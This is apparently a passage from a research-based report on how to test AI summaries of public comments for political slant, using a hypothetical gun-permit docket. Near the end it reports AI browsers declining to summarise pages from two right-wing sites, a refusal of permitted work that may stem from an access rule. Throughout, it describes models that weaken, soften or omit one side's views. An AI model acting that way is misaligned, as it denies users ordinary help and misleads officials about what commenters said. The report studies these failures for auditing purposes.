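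Differences in argument quality are probably a bigger danger for public comments. Kim and colleagues found that models summarised well-argued comments more faithfully than poorly argued ones, while deliberately adding spelling and grammar errors made almost no difference. A rewrite that tidies a commenter's spelling should therefore do little harm, but one that weakens the argument could create an apparent slant. The model that writes the mirror may lean left. If it writes better arguments for the permit than against it, the summariser will appear to favour the permit even if only argument quality affects its summaries. To check for this, the tester can have a model from another company, or campaigners from each side, write a second mirror and see whether *s* stays about the same.

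Some arguments have no counterpart on the other side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares how models write about paired subjects from the left and the right, including Obama and Reagan, Islam and Christianity, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. The last pair sets a policy against a constitutional right. An opponent of a gun permit can complain about paying to exercise a right named in the Constitution. A supporter has no clause of the same standing to cite, so any mirrored version of that complaint will be weaker or false.

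Mirrored comments can also differ in the history behind them. An opponent might warn that the police will refuse permits to black applicants. Replacing "black" with "white" keeps the length and form, but the new comment doesn't have the same record of discrimination behind it. A summary that gives the first comment more space may reflect that record rather than a preference for one side.

Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, tested how often this kind of problem arises when models explain social situations. One pair described a black employee and a white employee whom colleagues repeatedly interrupt in meetings. Han then replaced the racial labels with descriptions of how much authority each person had, and in other versions supplied evidence for or against an explanation. In two sets of runs, 11 and 12 of the 32 pairs looked like unequal treatment at first,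 but the result became less stable after these changes. The scores also depended on the instructions given to the judge model. Models have less freedom in summaries than in explanations, so the share of such pairs may be lower for summaries. Even so, a tester should not treat every gap between an original and its mirror as slant.

For the gun docket, the safest course is to have both camps mark the comments that have no fair mirror and to leave these out of both inputs. The tester should report how many comments were left out and what was in them. If they include most of the constitutional objections, a result of *s* = 0 would show only that the model fairly summarizes comments about fees, waiting times and safety. Officials would still have to compare its summaries of the constitutional arguments with the letters.

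## What experiments on summaries have found

Several research teams have given models tweets, parliamentary speeches or news articles from known political sides and measured which side the summaries favoured. Tweets are the closest to public comments because they are short, often angry statements of opinion, and the summariser has to combine many of them at once. Tests on public comments themselves, such as the one by Kim and colleagues, have so far provided little evidence about political slant.

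### Political tweets

*Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* drew 300 sets of 20 tweets from 1,967 that already had a left or right label. A third of the sets were balanced, a third 75% left-leaning and a third 75% right-leaning. Nine models older than ChatGPT, each a version of BART, T5 or GPT-2, summarised the sets. ChatGPT then split each summary into statements with one opinion each, and a classifier marked every statement as left or right. The classifier was correct on about 92% of the tweets held back to test it.

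Their score is the left's share of the input minus its share of the summary. Averaging the published scores of the nine models gives these shares:

| Input | Left's share of the tweets | Left's share of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly left | 75% | 72% |
| Balanced | 50% | 55% |
| Mostly right | 25% | 51% |

When the right wrote three-quarters of the tweets, it got only about half of the summary. All nine models under-represented it, by 20 to 35 points. The researchers conclude that the models lean left, but part of the gap is a majority effect. The equations for mirrored inputs can separate the two, with *m* as the majority effect and *s* as slant toward the left:

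75 + *m* + *s* = 72

75 + *m* − *s* = 49

This gives an *m* of −14.5 and an *s* of 11.5, so more than half of the right's loss came from being the larger side. If the slant were a constant 11.5 points, the left would have received 61.5% of the summaries of the balanced sets, but it received 55%. The slant therefore changed with the mix of tweets, and no single figure describes these models well.

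Models of this generation need extra training to summarise well, and that training usually increased their political lean. After standard training on example summaries of tweets, the left's share of the larger BART model's summaries of balanced sets of tweets rose from 52% to 79%. Training only a small set of added parameters raised it only to 55%. One possible reason for the increase is that the example summaries themselves leaned left.

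Those results are now dated, but the same team repeated the test on chat models. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) used 900 sets of 30 tweets in the same three mixes. When asked simply for a summary, GPT-4o (which Consult used), GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models gave shares that differed from the input shares by 27 to 31 points. These are absolute differences, so they don't show whether the summaries tilted left or right.

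Some of the 27-point gap may be due to chance. A summary contains only a handful of statements, and a model that picked eight at random from a balanced set would miss an even split by about 14 points on average. If the 27-point figure is an average of each summary's absolute gap, these misses would add up instead of cancelling out. A second scoring method, which matches the summaries' wording to the source tweets instead of classifying each statement, showed the under-represented side losing only about 8 points. An agency could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same summaries depending on how it scored them.

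Both experiments drew on the same collection of about 2,000 tweets, so the later one provides little evidence about how models treat other subjects. The labels also record political side rather than stance on a proposal. In the gun docket, the left-wing lawyer who opposes the permit would have a left label, and a summary that left out the lawyer's objection would appear to slant right.

A department that runs a model on its own computers may prune it, which means removing some of its internal numbers to save memory. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) found in *Less Is More?* that summaries of tweets and product reviews generally became less balanced as they pruned more, even where the usual quality scores held up. The department should therefore test the pruned version it will use.

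### Parliamentary debates

Summaries of parliamentary debates, like summaries of public comments, have to report what many people want and why, though speeches in parliament are longer and more polished than most comments. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches by members of seven party groups. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two smaller open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

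Standard scores compare the overall meaning of a summary with its source, so a summary that swaps two speakers' positions can still score well. To avoid this, the researchers had another model, Qwen3, extract everything a summary attributed to a given speaker. They then compared the extract with the speaker's actual speech. Human annotators checked the extracts for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate. From the comparison, the researchers calculated recall, which is how much of the speech reached the summary, and precision, which is how much of what the summary attributes to the speaker is supported by the speech.

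The Claude models represented left-of-centre groups better than other groups. The difference was in recall, meaning their summaries included more of what left-of-centre members said. The models did not noticeably misquote the other groups more. An official checking a comment tool would therefore miss this slant if they only verified each sentence of a summary, because it shows up only when the summary is compared with all the source material.

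Phi-4 showed the same pattern, but only when it summarised each speech separately before combining the results. When it received a whole debate at once, it left out so many speakers from the middle of the debate that the researchers could not detect any difference between parties. Summarising speech by speech improved coverage of these speakers in all five models, but it did not remove the left's advantage. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the effect of speaking order.

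Cunningham and colleagues report the party gap as differences in a similarity score, which do not convert into a share of the summary, so the gap's practical size is hard to judge. Its cause is also uncertain. Their party comparison adjusts for speaking order but apparently not for language, and elsewhere in the study they found that the models represented English speakers more faithfully. Party groups draw their members from different countries, so some of the gap may come from language.

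*Machine Minds and Political Divides*, a related project by Greene, Cross and Greene, estimates speakers' political positions from their original speeches and again from model-written summaries. Its conference abstract reports that the summaries introduce bias but does not give the direction or size of that bias.

### News articles: the FairNews study

News articles are less like public comments than tweets or debates are, because a reporter usually describes other people's views and a newspaper's political label covers everything it prints. The news experiments are still useful because one of them tested far more models than the work on tweets or debates. Huang and colleagues, whose fairness measures appear in the discussion of standards, built FairNews from 742 articles about 181 events. At least one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing outlet had covered each event, as classified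 by AllSides, an organisation that rates media bias.

They tested 13 open models from three families: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each model wrote summaries with the articles in four different orders, and the order made no significant difference. The study scored the summaries on five measures:

- the share of sentences with a neutral tone, which ranged from 36% to 53%;
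- the gap between the most and least represented of left, centre and right, which was 48 to 61 percentage points;
- the Wasserstein distance between the political mix of the articles and that of the summary, which was 0.41 to 0.59;
- the share of the people, places and organisations named in the articles that the summary also named, which was 7% to 10%;
- the difference in tone toward the two most frequent names, which was 0.28 to 0.34 as a Wasserstein distance.

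To measure which side the summaries favoured, which the measures above don't show, the researchers gave the models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles and used a classifier to estimate the mix in the summaries. A balanced summary would score about 0.33 for each group. The last column below excludes the centre and shows the left's share of the combined left and right scores, so 50% would be even.

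| Model | Left | Centre | Right | Left's share without the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.414 | 0.211 | 0.375 | 52% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.303 | 0.072 | 0.625 | 33% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.268 | 0.180 | 0.553 | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.251 | 0.093 | 0.656 | 28% |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.307 | 0.199 | 0.495 | 38% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.374 | 0.062 | 0.564 | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.392 | 0.068 | 0.540 | 42% |
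| Llama 3 70B | 0.382 | 0.053 | 0.564 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.541 | 0.065 | 0.394 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.483 | 0.041 | 0.475 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.440 | 0.082 | 0.478 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.456 | 0.055 | 0.489 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.266 | 0.223 | 0.511 | 34% |

Only the smallest Qwen2.5 model clearly favoured the left over the right. The researchers describe the smaller Qwen2.5 models as the most left-leaning because the left made up 0.44 to 0.54 of their output, but these models also over-represented the right, and the others in this group mainly under-represented the centre. Ten of the 13 models tested gave more weight to the right than to the left, and the 4B and 27B versions of Gemma did so by a wide margin. This is surprising, since Aldahoul and colleagues had found that versions of Llama and Qwen answered a voter survey much like strong Democrats.

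The tilt to the right may come from how the texts were labelled, so it is too early to conclude that these models favour the right when they summarise. The articles were labelled using ratings of their publishers, while the summaries were labelled by a classifier that read the text. These methods may disagree even when a summary keeps the article's lean. A centrist article often quotes a Democrat and then a Republican, and a classifier could mark a faithful summary of it as partly left and partly right. Running the same classifier on the original articles would show how much of the missing centre, and of the tilt to the right, comes from the classifier.

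If the loss of the centre is real, it would matter for public comments. In the gun docket, the centre would be the hunters who accept background checks but object to the $200 fee. A summary could leave them out and still divide its space correctly between firm supporters and firm opponents. Testers should therefore count mixed and conditional comments as a separate group.

### Model size, corrective prompts and judges

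The study's main conclusion is that mid-sized models are the fairest. The results for Llama 3 8B support this well, since it was the best of its family on four of the five measures. Gemma 3 12B was also best on four, but it was the worst of its family at keeping the political mix of the articles, and on balanced input it represented the right twice as much as the left. Qwen2.5 7B was clearly the best of its family only on tone toward named people and organisations. For a buyer who cares mainly about slant, the measure of political mix is more useful than an overall ranking.

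Huang and colleagues then tried four prompts meant to reduce bias. One told the model to separate fact from opinion and balance the perspectives, and another told it that it was an unbiased assistant. A "structured" prompt gave guidelines for covering several viewpoints, and a "reference" prompt named each article's publisher and political leaning. In the mid-sized models, the structured prompt improved results most consistently, while the effects of the others depended on the model and the measure. None did much to reduce bias in tone toward named people and organisations. In all three families, the summaries also kept fewer names when the corrective prompts were used.

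The reference prompt increased neutral wording the most but also did the most damage to the quality of the summaries. The structured prompt instructs the model to mention alternative views that it can infer from the text, so its summaries of public comments could include concessions that no commenter made.

The last remedy was to choose among finished summaries. The largest model in each family compared that family's summaries in pairs and judged them. Llama's selected summaries represented the groups more equally and were otherwise about the same. Gemma's came closer to the mix of the articles but got worse on most other measures, and Qwen's hardly changed.

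The judge's instructions may partly explain these weak results. They called for both fair coverage of all parties (the equal standard) and emphasis that matched the sources (the proportional standard). They also called for both a neutral tone and the original tone toward each person. These criteria often conflict, so an agency that uses a judge model should include only its chosen standard in the instructions.

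### Other studies of news

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) found a much smaller slant. The team asked Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models for neutral summaries of centrist outlets' reports on 1,018 political events. They measured whether each summary was more similar to a left-wing or a right-wing outlet's article about the same event. Most summaries were about equally similar to both. Gemini's were slightly closer to the right than GPT's, by 0.14 standard deviations.

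This is mildly reassuring, but the method could miss a real slant. Two articles about the same vote share most of their names and facts, so their similarity scores may barely reflect a difference in politics. The models also received only centrist reports, so they never had to divide space between competing sides, which is the main difficulty in summarising comments.

An older experiment found a Democratic tilt. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models, all now obsolete, wrote three summaries of each article: an ordinary one, a pro-Democratic one and a pro-Republican one. The researchers trained one classifier to tell the ordinary summaries from the pro-Democratic ones, and another to tell them from the pro-Republican ones. If the first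 task is harder, the ordinary summaries must resemble the pro-Democratic ones more. Their index is the difference in accuracy:

index = accuracy (Democratic vs ordinary) − accuracy (Republican vs ordinary)

A negative result means a Democratic tilt. The average was −2.83 percentage points. The most extreme result was −9.49, for Google's PaLM 2 on guns. Another model, Vicuna, scored +1.33 on the same topic.

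The index never compares a summary with its article, so it cannot show whether the summary added any slant. If the articles leaned Democratic, an accurate summary would too. The result also depends on how the models imitate each party. If a model's pro-Republican summaries are crude, they are easy to recognise, and its ordinary summaries look Democratic by comparison. The score of −9.49 does not mean that Republicans lost 9.49% of the space.

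### The results side by side

The figures below use different scales, so nobody should average them.

| Study | Source text | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* | Tweets | Change in the left's share, average of nine old models | +5 points on balanced input, +26 on mostly right input, −3 on mostly left input |
| *REFER* | Tweets | Absolute gap between input and summary shares, four newer models | 27–31 points, no direction |
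| Cunningham and colleagues | Parliamentary speeches | Similarity between a speech and what the summary reports of it | Left-of-centre groups more fully included, clearest in Claude models |
| Huang and colleagues (FairNews) | News | Left's share without the centre, balanced input, 13 models | From 8 points above an even split to 22 below |
| Zhang and colleagues | News | Similarity to left-wing and right-wing coverage | Gemini 0.14 standard deviations to the right of GPT |
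| Vijay and colleagues | News | Difference in classifier accuracy, four obsolete models | 2.8 points toward Democrats on average, 9.5 at most |

These results suggest that a slant of 5 to 10 points is plausible in summaries of public comments. On balanced input, the old models' summaries of tweets shifted by about 5 points, and eight of the 13 FairNews models were within about 10 points of an even split. A slant of 20 points is possible but would be unusual. This estimate is rough because it relies on classifiers that may be slanted themselves and on texts that are not comments. People commenting on a proposal often state their side plainly, which could make comments easier to summarise fairly than tweets or news.

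In the gun docket, a 5-point slant toward the supporters would reduce the opponents' share of the summary from 60% to 55%, and readers would still see that most commenters opposed the permit. A 10-point slant would make the two sides look equal. Printing the tally next to the summary would correct that impression, but it would not restore arguments the summary left out.

The direction of the slant is harder to predict than its size. The results for tweets and parliamentary debates lean left, while most of the FairNews models tilted right. Measuring space alone can also miss changes in news summaries. The audit of AI browsers, for example, found that summaries weakened partisan stances by uneven amounts. An agency should therefore test its own model for slant in both directions. A mirrored test with 25 summaries of each input should detect a 5-point slant on a single docket.

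## Ruling out other causes of an uneven summary

A summary can underrepresent one side for reasons unrelated to politics. That side's view may be rare, its comments may be short or weakly argued, or they may appear in a part of the input that the model uses less. The judge model or classifier used for scoring may also make more mistakes with one side.

These causes are easier to separate if the tester scores each comment instead of the whole summary. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) does this with a measure called Equal Coverage, and *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) sets out the calculation. For each comment, a program estimates the probability that the summary covers it, then subtracts the average for all comments. Averaging the results for each side shows which side the summary covers less. Suppose a summary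 covers 90 of the 120 comments against the gun permit (75%) and 50 of the 80 in favour (62.5%). The overall average is 70%, so opponents are 5 points above it and supporters 7.5 below. One sentence can cover all 45 of the gun club's letters, so repeated comments don't need extra space in the summary. The tester can then check whether a comment's length or position predicts coverage better than its side does.

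### Rare views

The fullest evidence on rare views comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The study collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, 3,000 opinions in all. Half the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance, and half were open, such as how to improve tipping. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it. The full dataset is called DeliberationBank.

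They used 3,600 of these responses to train a small judge model, DeliberationJudge, which reads one opinion and one summary and scores the summary from 0 to 1 on each quality. They then used it to compare 18 models on sets of 10 to 300 opinions. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62.

For the test of rare views, the team collected about 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and about 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. Each person also said whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries were less representative of the people who said yes than of everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

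People can misjudge how common their views are, so the researchers also used software to find opinions that were unlike the rest. The software's selection barely overlapped with the self-described minority. The average gap for the selected opinions was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Random groups of the same size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in group size does not explain the gap.

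These findings compare rare views with common ones, not left with right, so they aren't evidence of political slant. Someone with an uncommon view on tariffs could be a free-market Republican who dislikes them or a trade-union Democrat who wants them. The software also picked the most unusual tenth of the positive, negative and neutral answers separately, so the unusual group had about the same mix of stances as everyone else. The summaries still represented that group less well.

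A model that neglects rare views would appear slanted wherever one party is outnumbered. If 180 of 200 comments from a rural county opposed the gun permit, the model would underrepresent the 20 supporters and appear to slant right. In a city with the numbers reversed, it would appear to slant left. Mirrored inputs can separate the two effects, but comparing equally rare views from opposite sides of a single docket takes less work. For example, the comparison could be between the 15 hunters who accept background checks but object to the fee and the wait, and 15 supporters who want the permit only if it is free. If the summaries omit both groups about equally often, rarity is a likelier explanation than slant.

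### Short or weakly argued comments

A longer comment usually contains more claims, so a summary is more likely to match at least one of them. If one side writes longer comments, this can produce a large gap in coverage even when the model treats both sides the same. In the example below, the model covers 80% of long comments and 50% of short ones, whichever side wrote them.

| Comments | Opponents: covered / total | Supporters: covered / total |
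|---|---|---|
| Long | 24 / 30 (80%) | 48 / 60 (80%) |
| Short | 45 / 90 (50%) | 10 / 20 (50%) |
| All | 69 / 120 (57.5%) | 58 / 80 (72.5%) |

The 15-point gap in the bottom row exists only because supporters wrote more long comments. Comparing comments of similar length tests for this. If a gap remains within each row, length does not fully explain it.

Argument quality needs a similar check, since Kim and colleagues found that models summarised well-argued comments more faithfully. Differences in argument quality may also explain part of the gap in DeliberationBank, because people who thought they were in a minority tended to write less confidently or clearly. For the gun docket, supporters and opponents of the permit could grade the arguments before anyone sees a summary, and the tester could then compare comments with similar grades. Using a language model instead of these graders is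 risky. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested open reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, and all of them scored left-leaning statements higher than paired right-leaning ones.

Models may also favour one kind of argument. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark based on US rulemakings, compared comments written by models with comments written by people. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims but 16% of people's, and claims from personal experience were almost absent from the models' comments (0.8%). The models were writing comments rather than summarising them, so the preference may not carry over to summaries. If it does, a summary would give less space to a gun owner who describes living an hour from the nearest police station, and more to a lawyer making a procedural point for either side.

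### Comments late in the input

The order of comments matters politically when one side's comments arrive together. If the gun club's 45 letters came in the first week and a gun-safety group's came on the last night, a tool that processes comments by date would have the two campaigns at opposite ends of its input.

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested the effect of article order using news about abortion. Each of 40 sets had one article in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every set in all six possible orders. An article was closer in meaning to the summary when it came first, whatever its stance. The advantage was small, at 0.02 to 0.04 on the similarity score, and two other measures showed no significant effect.

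The effect was larger for older models summarising tweets. In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (Olabisi and Agrawal, 2024), each input had 30 tweets in each of three dialects of American English. When the tweets were grouped by dialect, most of the seven models wrote summaries that were closest to the first group. The average gap in similarity between the best- and worst-represented dialects was 0.09 to 0.14, compared with 0.04 when the tweets were shuffled. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model tested, had a gap of 0.05 or 0.06 in any order.

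Zhu and colleagues found that an opinion's position had no consistent effect when GPT-5 Mini and a Qwen3 model summarised 500 or 1,000 opinions. Order may therefore matter less for newer models, but input length also matters. According to *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), models tend to miss material in the middle until the input fills about half of their context window, the most text they can take in at once. Beyond that, they do better with material near the end.

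The tester should shuffle the comments before every run so that neither side keeps the better positions. The tester can also check how much order matters in the agency's own tool by running it with all the opponents' comments first and then with all the supporters' comments first.

### Errors in the scorer

When Zhu and colleagues gave general-purpose models the same instructions as their human raters, the models' scores never correlated with the human ratings above 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. DeliberationJudge reached about 0.48, but only 0.05 to 0.23 on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, so an agency could not rely on it for a docket about guns. The 0.08 gap for minority opinions is also based on this judge's scores rather than human ratings. If the judge is poor at detecting vague or unusual opinions in a summary, that may have created some of the gap,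 and the comparison with random groups would not show this.

People disagree about summaries too, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a judge is bad. For a fairer comparison, He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, hold out one human rater at a time, measure how well that rater agrees with the median of the others, and use the result as a baseline for the judge. In their tests on software texts, the best judges from earlier studies still scored below this baseline overall. The baseline can't be calculated for DeliberationBank, which has only one rater for each pairing of an opinion and a summary. But DeliberationJudge reached 0.48 on the same ratings, which shows that the general models could have done better.

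Other recent evidence is more favourable to models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text labelling from 14 political science papers with 13 models and found that the recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The disagreements also tended to be about the same difficult texts. In a test of slant, however, the direction of the errors matters more than their number, because a judge that makes few errors can still distort the result if most of them affect one side.

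*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen. Nine models summarised news articles with instructions to lean left, lean right or stay in the centre, and Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the summaries. It recognised 85% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's left-leaning summaries but only 61% of its right-leaning ones. Across the models, it labelled most of the summaries it missed as centrist.

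Either Gemini overlooked right-wing language or the models wrote weak right-wing summaries. Weak summaries are the more likely explanation, because when Zhang and colleagues had four models label news articles, Gemini was the best at recognising right-wing articles and the worst at recognising left-wing ones, while GPT did better with left-wing articles. However, the two teams may have used different versions of Gemini. The direction of the errors also depended on the topic. All four models tended to place articles about elections too far right, and three of them placed articles about race too far left.

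If a scorer did recognise 85% of left-wing sentences and 61% of right-wing ones, and marked the rest as neutral, it would misjudge even a perfectly balanced summary. The left's apparent share would be

85 / (85 + 61) = 58%

This would look like a slant of 8 points, within the plausible range of 5 to 10 for real summaries. A mirrored test would not remove the error, because the scorer would miss more right-wing sentences in both versions. The error would add to *s*, the estimate of slant.

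Using several judges does not solve this if they share the same error. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) chose three judges with different political leans and tested them on a left-wing, a right-wing and a balanced text. The judges agreed closely with one another in the main experiment, but all three placed the balanced text left of centre, at an average of 15.5 on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The study used only one balanced text, and that text may itself have leaned left.

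High overall agreement can also hide a problem with one topic. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the political stance of chatbots' answers. Their scores correlated at 0.92 overall but only 0.40 on gun control. Timoneda also compared the two models' scores with hand scores for answers about abortion, but none of those answers argued for restricting it, so the comparison could not show whether the models scored both sides equally well.

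Smaller classifiers built for political text can be even less reliable when the kind of text changes. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) reports that one scored 80 out of 100 on political podcasts and 15 on another collection. Faulborn and colleagues replaced a ready-made stance classifier after it matched their hand labels poorly.

### Checking the scorer with raters from both sides

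For the gun docket, the tester could pair each of the 80 supporters' comments and 80 of the opponents' comments with a summary. Three people who support the permit and three who oppose it would judge whether the summary covers each comment, without seeing the judge model's answers. The tester should remove party names first, because *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) warns that models, like people, may use them as a shortcut when labelling a statement.

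Suppose the raters find that the summaries cover 50 comments from each side, and the judge model recognises 47 of the supporters' and 40 of the opponents'. It misses 6% of the supporters' comments and 20% of the opponents', a difference of 14 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 27. The judge probably favours the supporters, but the tester would need more comments to say by how much. The tester should also count the comments that the judge wrongly marks as covered for each side. With six raters, the tester can also use the held-out comparison from He and colleagues.

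The raters will have their own biases. *EVINCE* (2024) describes an older study in which Republicans often saw news about Republican scandals as biased against their party, while Democrats thought the same coverage was neutral. The tester should therefore report the answers of the permit's supporters and opponents separately before combining them. If both groups find that the summaries cover fewer of the opponents' comments, the judge model's errors cannot explain the gap.

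## Checking whether strong views are softened, and whether evenly

A summary that softens one side's views more than the other's is slanted, however fairly it divides its space. Softening covers several different changes, and some do much more harm than others. Suppose an opponent of the gun permit writes:

"You morons want me to wait six weeks and pay $200 while my ex, who has already broken in once, knows exactly where I live. The nearest deputy is an hour away. I'm furious. People will die because of this. Kill it."

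A comment tool could do any of these things with it:

| What the tool does | What the official reads |
|---|---|
| Drops the abuse but keeps the point | "I'm furious that I would have to wait six weeks and pay $200 while my ex, who has already broken in once, knows exactly where I live. The nearest deputy is an hour away. People will die because of this. Kill it." |
| Lowers the emotional tone | "The commenter opposes the permit because of the six-week wait and the $200 fee. A former partner has already broken in once, and the nearest deputy is an hour away. People will die if the permit goes ahead, the commenter writes." |
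| Weakens the claim | "The commenter has some concerns about safety during the waiting period and suggests reviewing its length." |
| Refuses or omits the comment | Nothing, or an error message |

Leaving out the insult loses nothing the agency needs. Softening the tone hides how strongly the commenter feels, which is a fault only if the agency's standard requires summaries to preserve tone. The weakened version is worse because it turns a demand to drop the permit into a request to adjust it and omits the break-in, the fee and the deaths. A fact-checker might still accept it, because a commenter who expects deaths does have safety concerns.

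Models may turn opposition into requests for changes when restating comments. When GPT-5 mini wrote its own comments on 558 federal dockets, 86% of its claims asked the agency to modify the rule and 5% opposed it outright, according to *DOCKET*. In comments by real people, the shares were 44% and 30%. Restating someone else's comment is a different task, but a tester should check for the same shift.

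Models have trouble removing abuse without changing the tone. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who complains rudely about a slow delivery. A keyword filter blocks the message, and a model rewrites it so politely that the service agent misreads it. A faithful rewrite would remove the insults but keep the customer's annoyance.

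Researchers had 17 models rewrite 1,556 abusive Chinese texts. GPT-4o left 18% of its rewrites abusive and made 15% too polite, while Gemini 2.5 Flash left 36% abusive and made 5% too polite. The texts were fairly mild, because the team had removed hate speech and personal attacks. Human annotators still had to correct 1,085 of the drafts that another model, Qwen-Max, had written for the dataset, and accepted 482.

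*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that public forums often favour formal reasoning, so a model that turns an emotional story into a structured argument can help institutions hear it. An official might find it easier to act on "victims of domestic violence need an exemption from the wait" than on a furious letter, but this commenter never asked for an exemption. A tool that restates comments this way should keep the original demand and link to the full text.

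### What the audit of AI browsers found

The largest test of softening used news articles. In July 2026, Xia and colleagues published *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, an audit of the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. They sampled political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. All three browsers produced usable summaries of 13,777 articles, giving 41,331 summaries. GPT-5.2 rated every article and summary for anger, fear and attitude to each party.

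On average, 56.1% of the angry articles got a less angry summary, and only 2.3% of the articles without anger got an angry one. Edge reduced anger most often (73%) and Comet least often (42%). Fear fell less often, in 21.2% of the summaries of fearful articles, and it appeared in 11.7% of the summaries of articles that had none.

*Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) found a similar pattern when it used models to calm news text on purpose. Anger fell by about 29%, mainly because the models replaced words such as "outrage" with neutral ones, while fear hardly changed. Fear in the news often comes from the events reported, such as a war or a flood, so changing the wording does little to reduce it.

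This difference could produce slant in the gun docket even if the model has no political lean. Suppose opponents of the permit mostly write in anger at the government, and supporters mostly write in fear of shootings. A model that removes anger more readily than fear would soften the opponents' comments more.

The audit also compared how often the summaries neutralised praise and criticism of each party:

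| Article's attitude | Number of articles | Share with a more neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |

Praise and criticism of Democrats faded about equally often. Praise of Republicans faded nearly twice as often as criticism of them.

Checking each sentence for accuracy would not have revealed this. On average, the articles fully supported about 83% of the sentences in their summaries, and accuracy did not differ significantly between left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. In the gun docket, "Supporters warned that children will die without the permit" and "Opponents raised concerns about the waiting period" could likewise both be accurate and take up similar space, but an official who read them would conclude that only the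 supporters think lives are at stake.

### Whether the browsers or the articles caused the difference

Xia and colleagues offer another explanation, based on a close reading of a small sample. Praise often lies in the framing or in one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses, while criticism tends to be part of the substance and so is kept. Articles hostile to Republicans were usually about that criticism throughout, whereas criticism of Democrats was often a side issue in an article that praised Republicans. In the full sample, 27% of the articles hostile to Democrats also favoured Republicans, but only 14% of those hostile to Republicans also favoured Democrats.

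Labelling errors may add to the pattern. If GPT-5.2 wrongly labels an article as favourable to Republicans, it may well label the summary correctly as neutral, and the change will look like softening. Such errors usually make up a larger share of a rare label than of a common one. Articles hostile to Republicans were by far the largest group, and they showed the least softening.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the differences between browsers, because all three summarised the same articles. Edge and Chrome neutralised articles favourable to Democrats about equally often (37% and 38%), but Edge neutralised 53% of articles favourable to Republicans, compared with 40% for Chrome. Edge usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6% of its summaries of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats.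 This is the audit's best evidence that a tool itself can soften one side more than the other, though it concerns only one of the three browsers.

The direction also depended on the topic. On immigration, 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones got more neutral summaries. On guns, the figures were 28% for right-leaning articles and 36% for left-leaning ones. Only 162 of the articles were about guns, so this result is rough, but it is a good reason not to apply the audit's overall figures to the gun docket.

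Some summaries made a view sound stronger. An MSNBC article used 20 paragraphs and quotations from both sides to discuss whether Americans would receive "DOGE dividend checks", but its summaries opened by saying that the payments were almost certainly not going to happen. In the gun docket, a summary that drops hedges could present a hunter who "might accept" the permit at a lower fee as simply opposed to it.

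The audit's percentages cover only finished summaries, so they miss views on pages the browsers would not summarise. Xia and colleagues had planned to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge, two sites with large right-wing readerships, but the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. Comet's message attributed the refusals to the user's or organisation's settings, so the cause may have been an access rule rather than the content.

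### Why editing can add emotion

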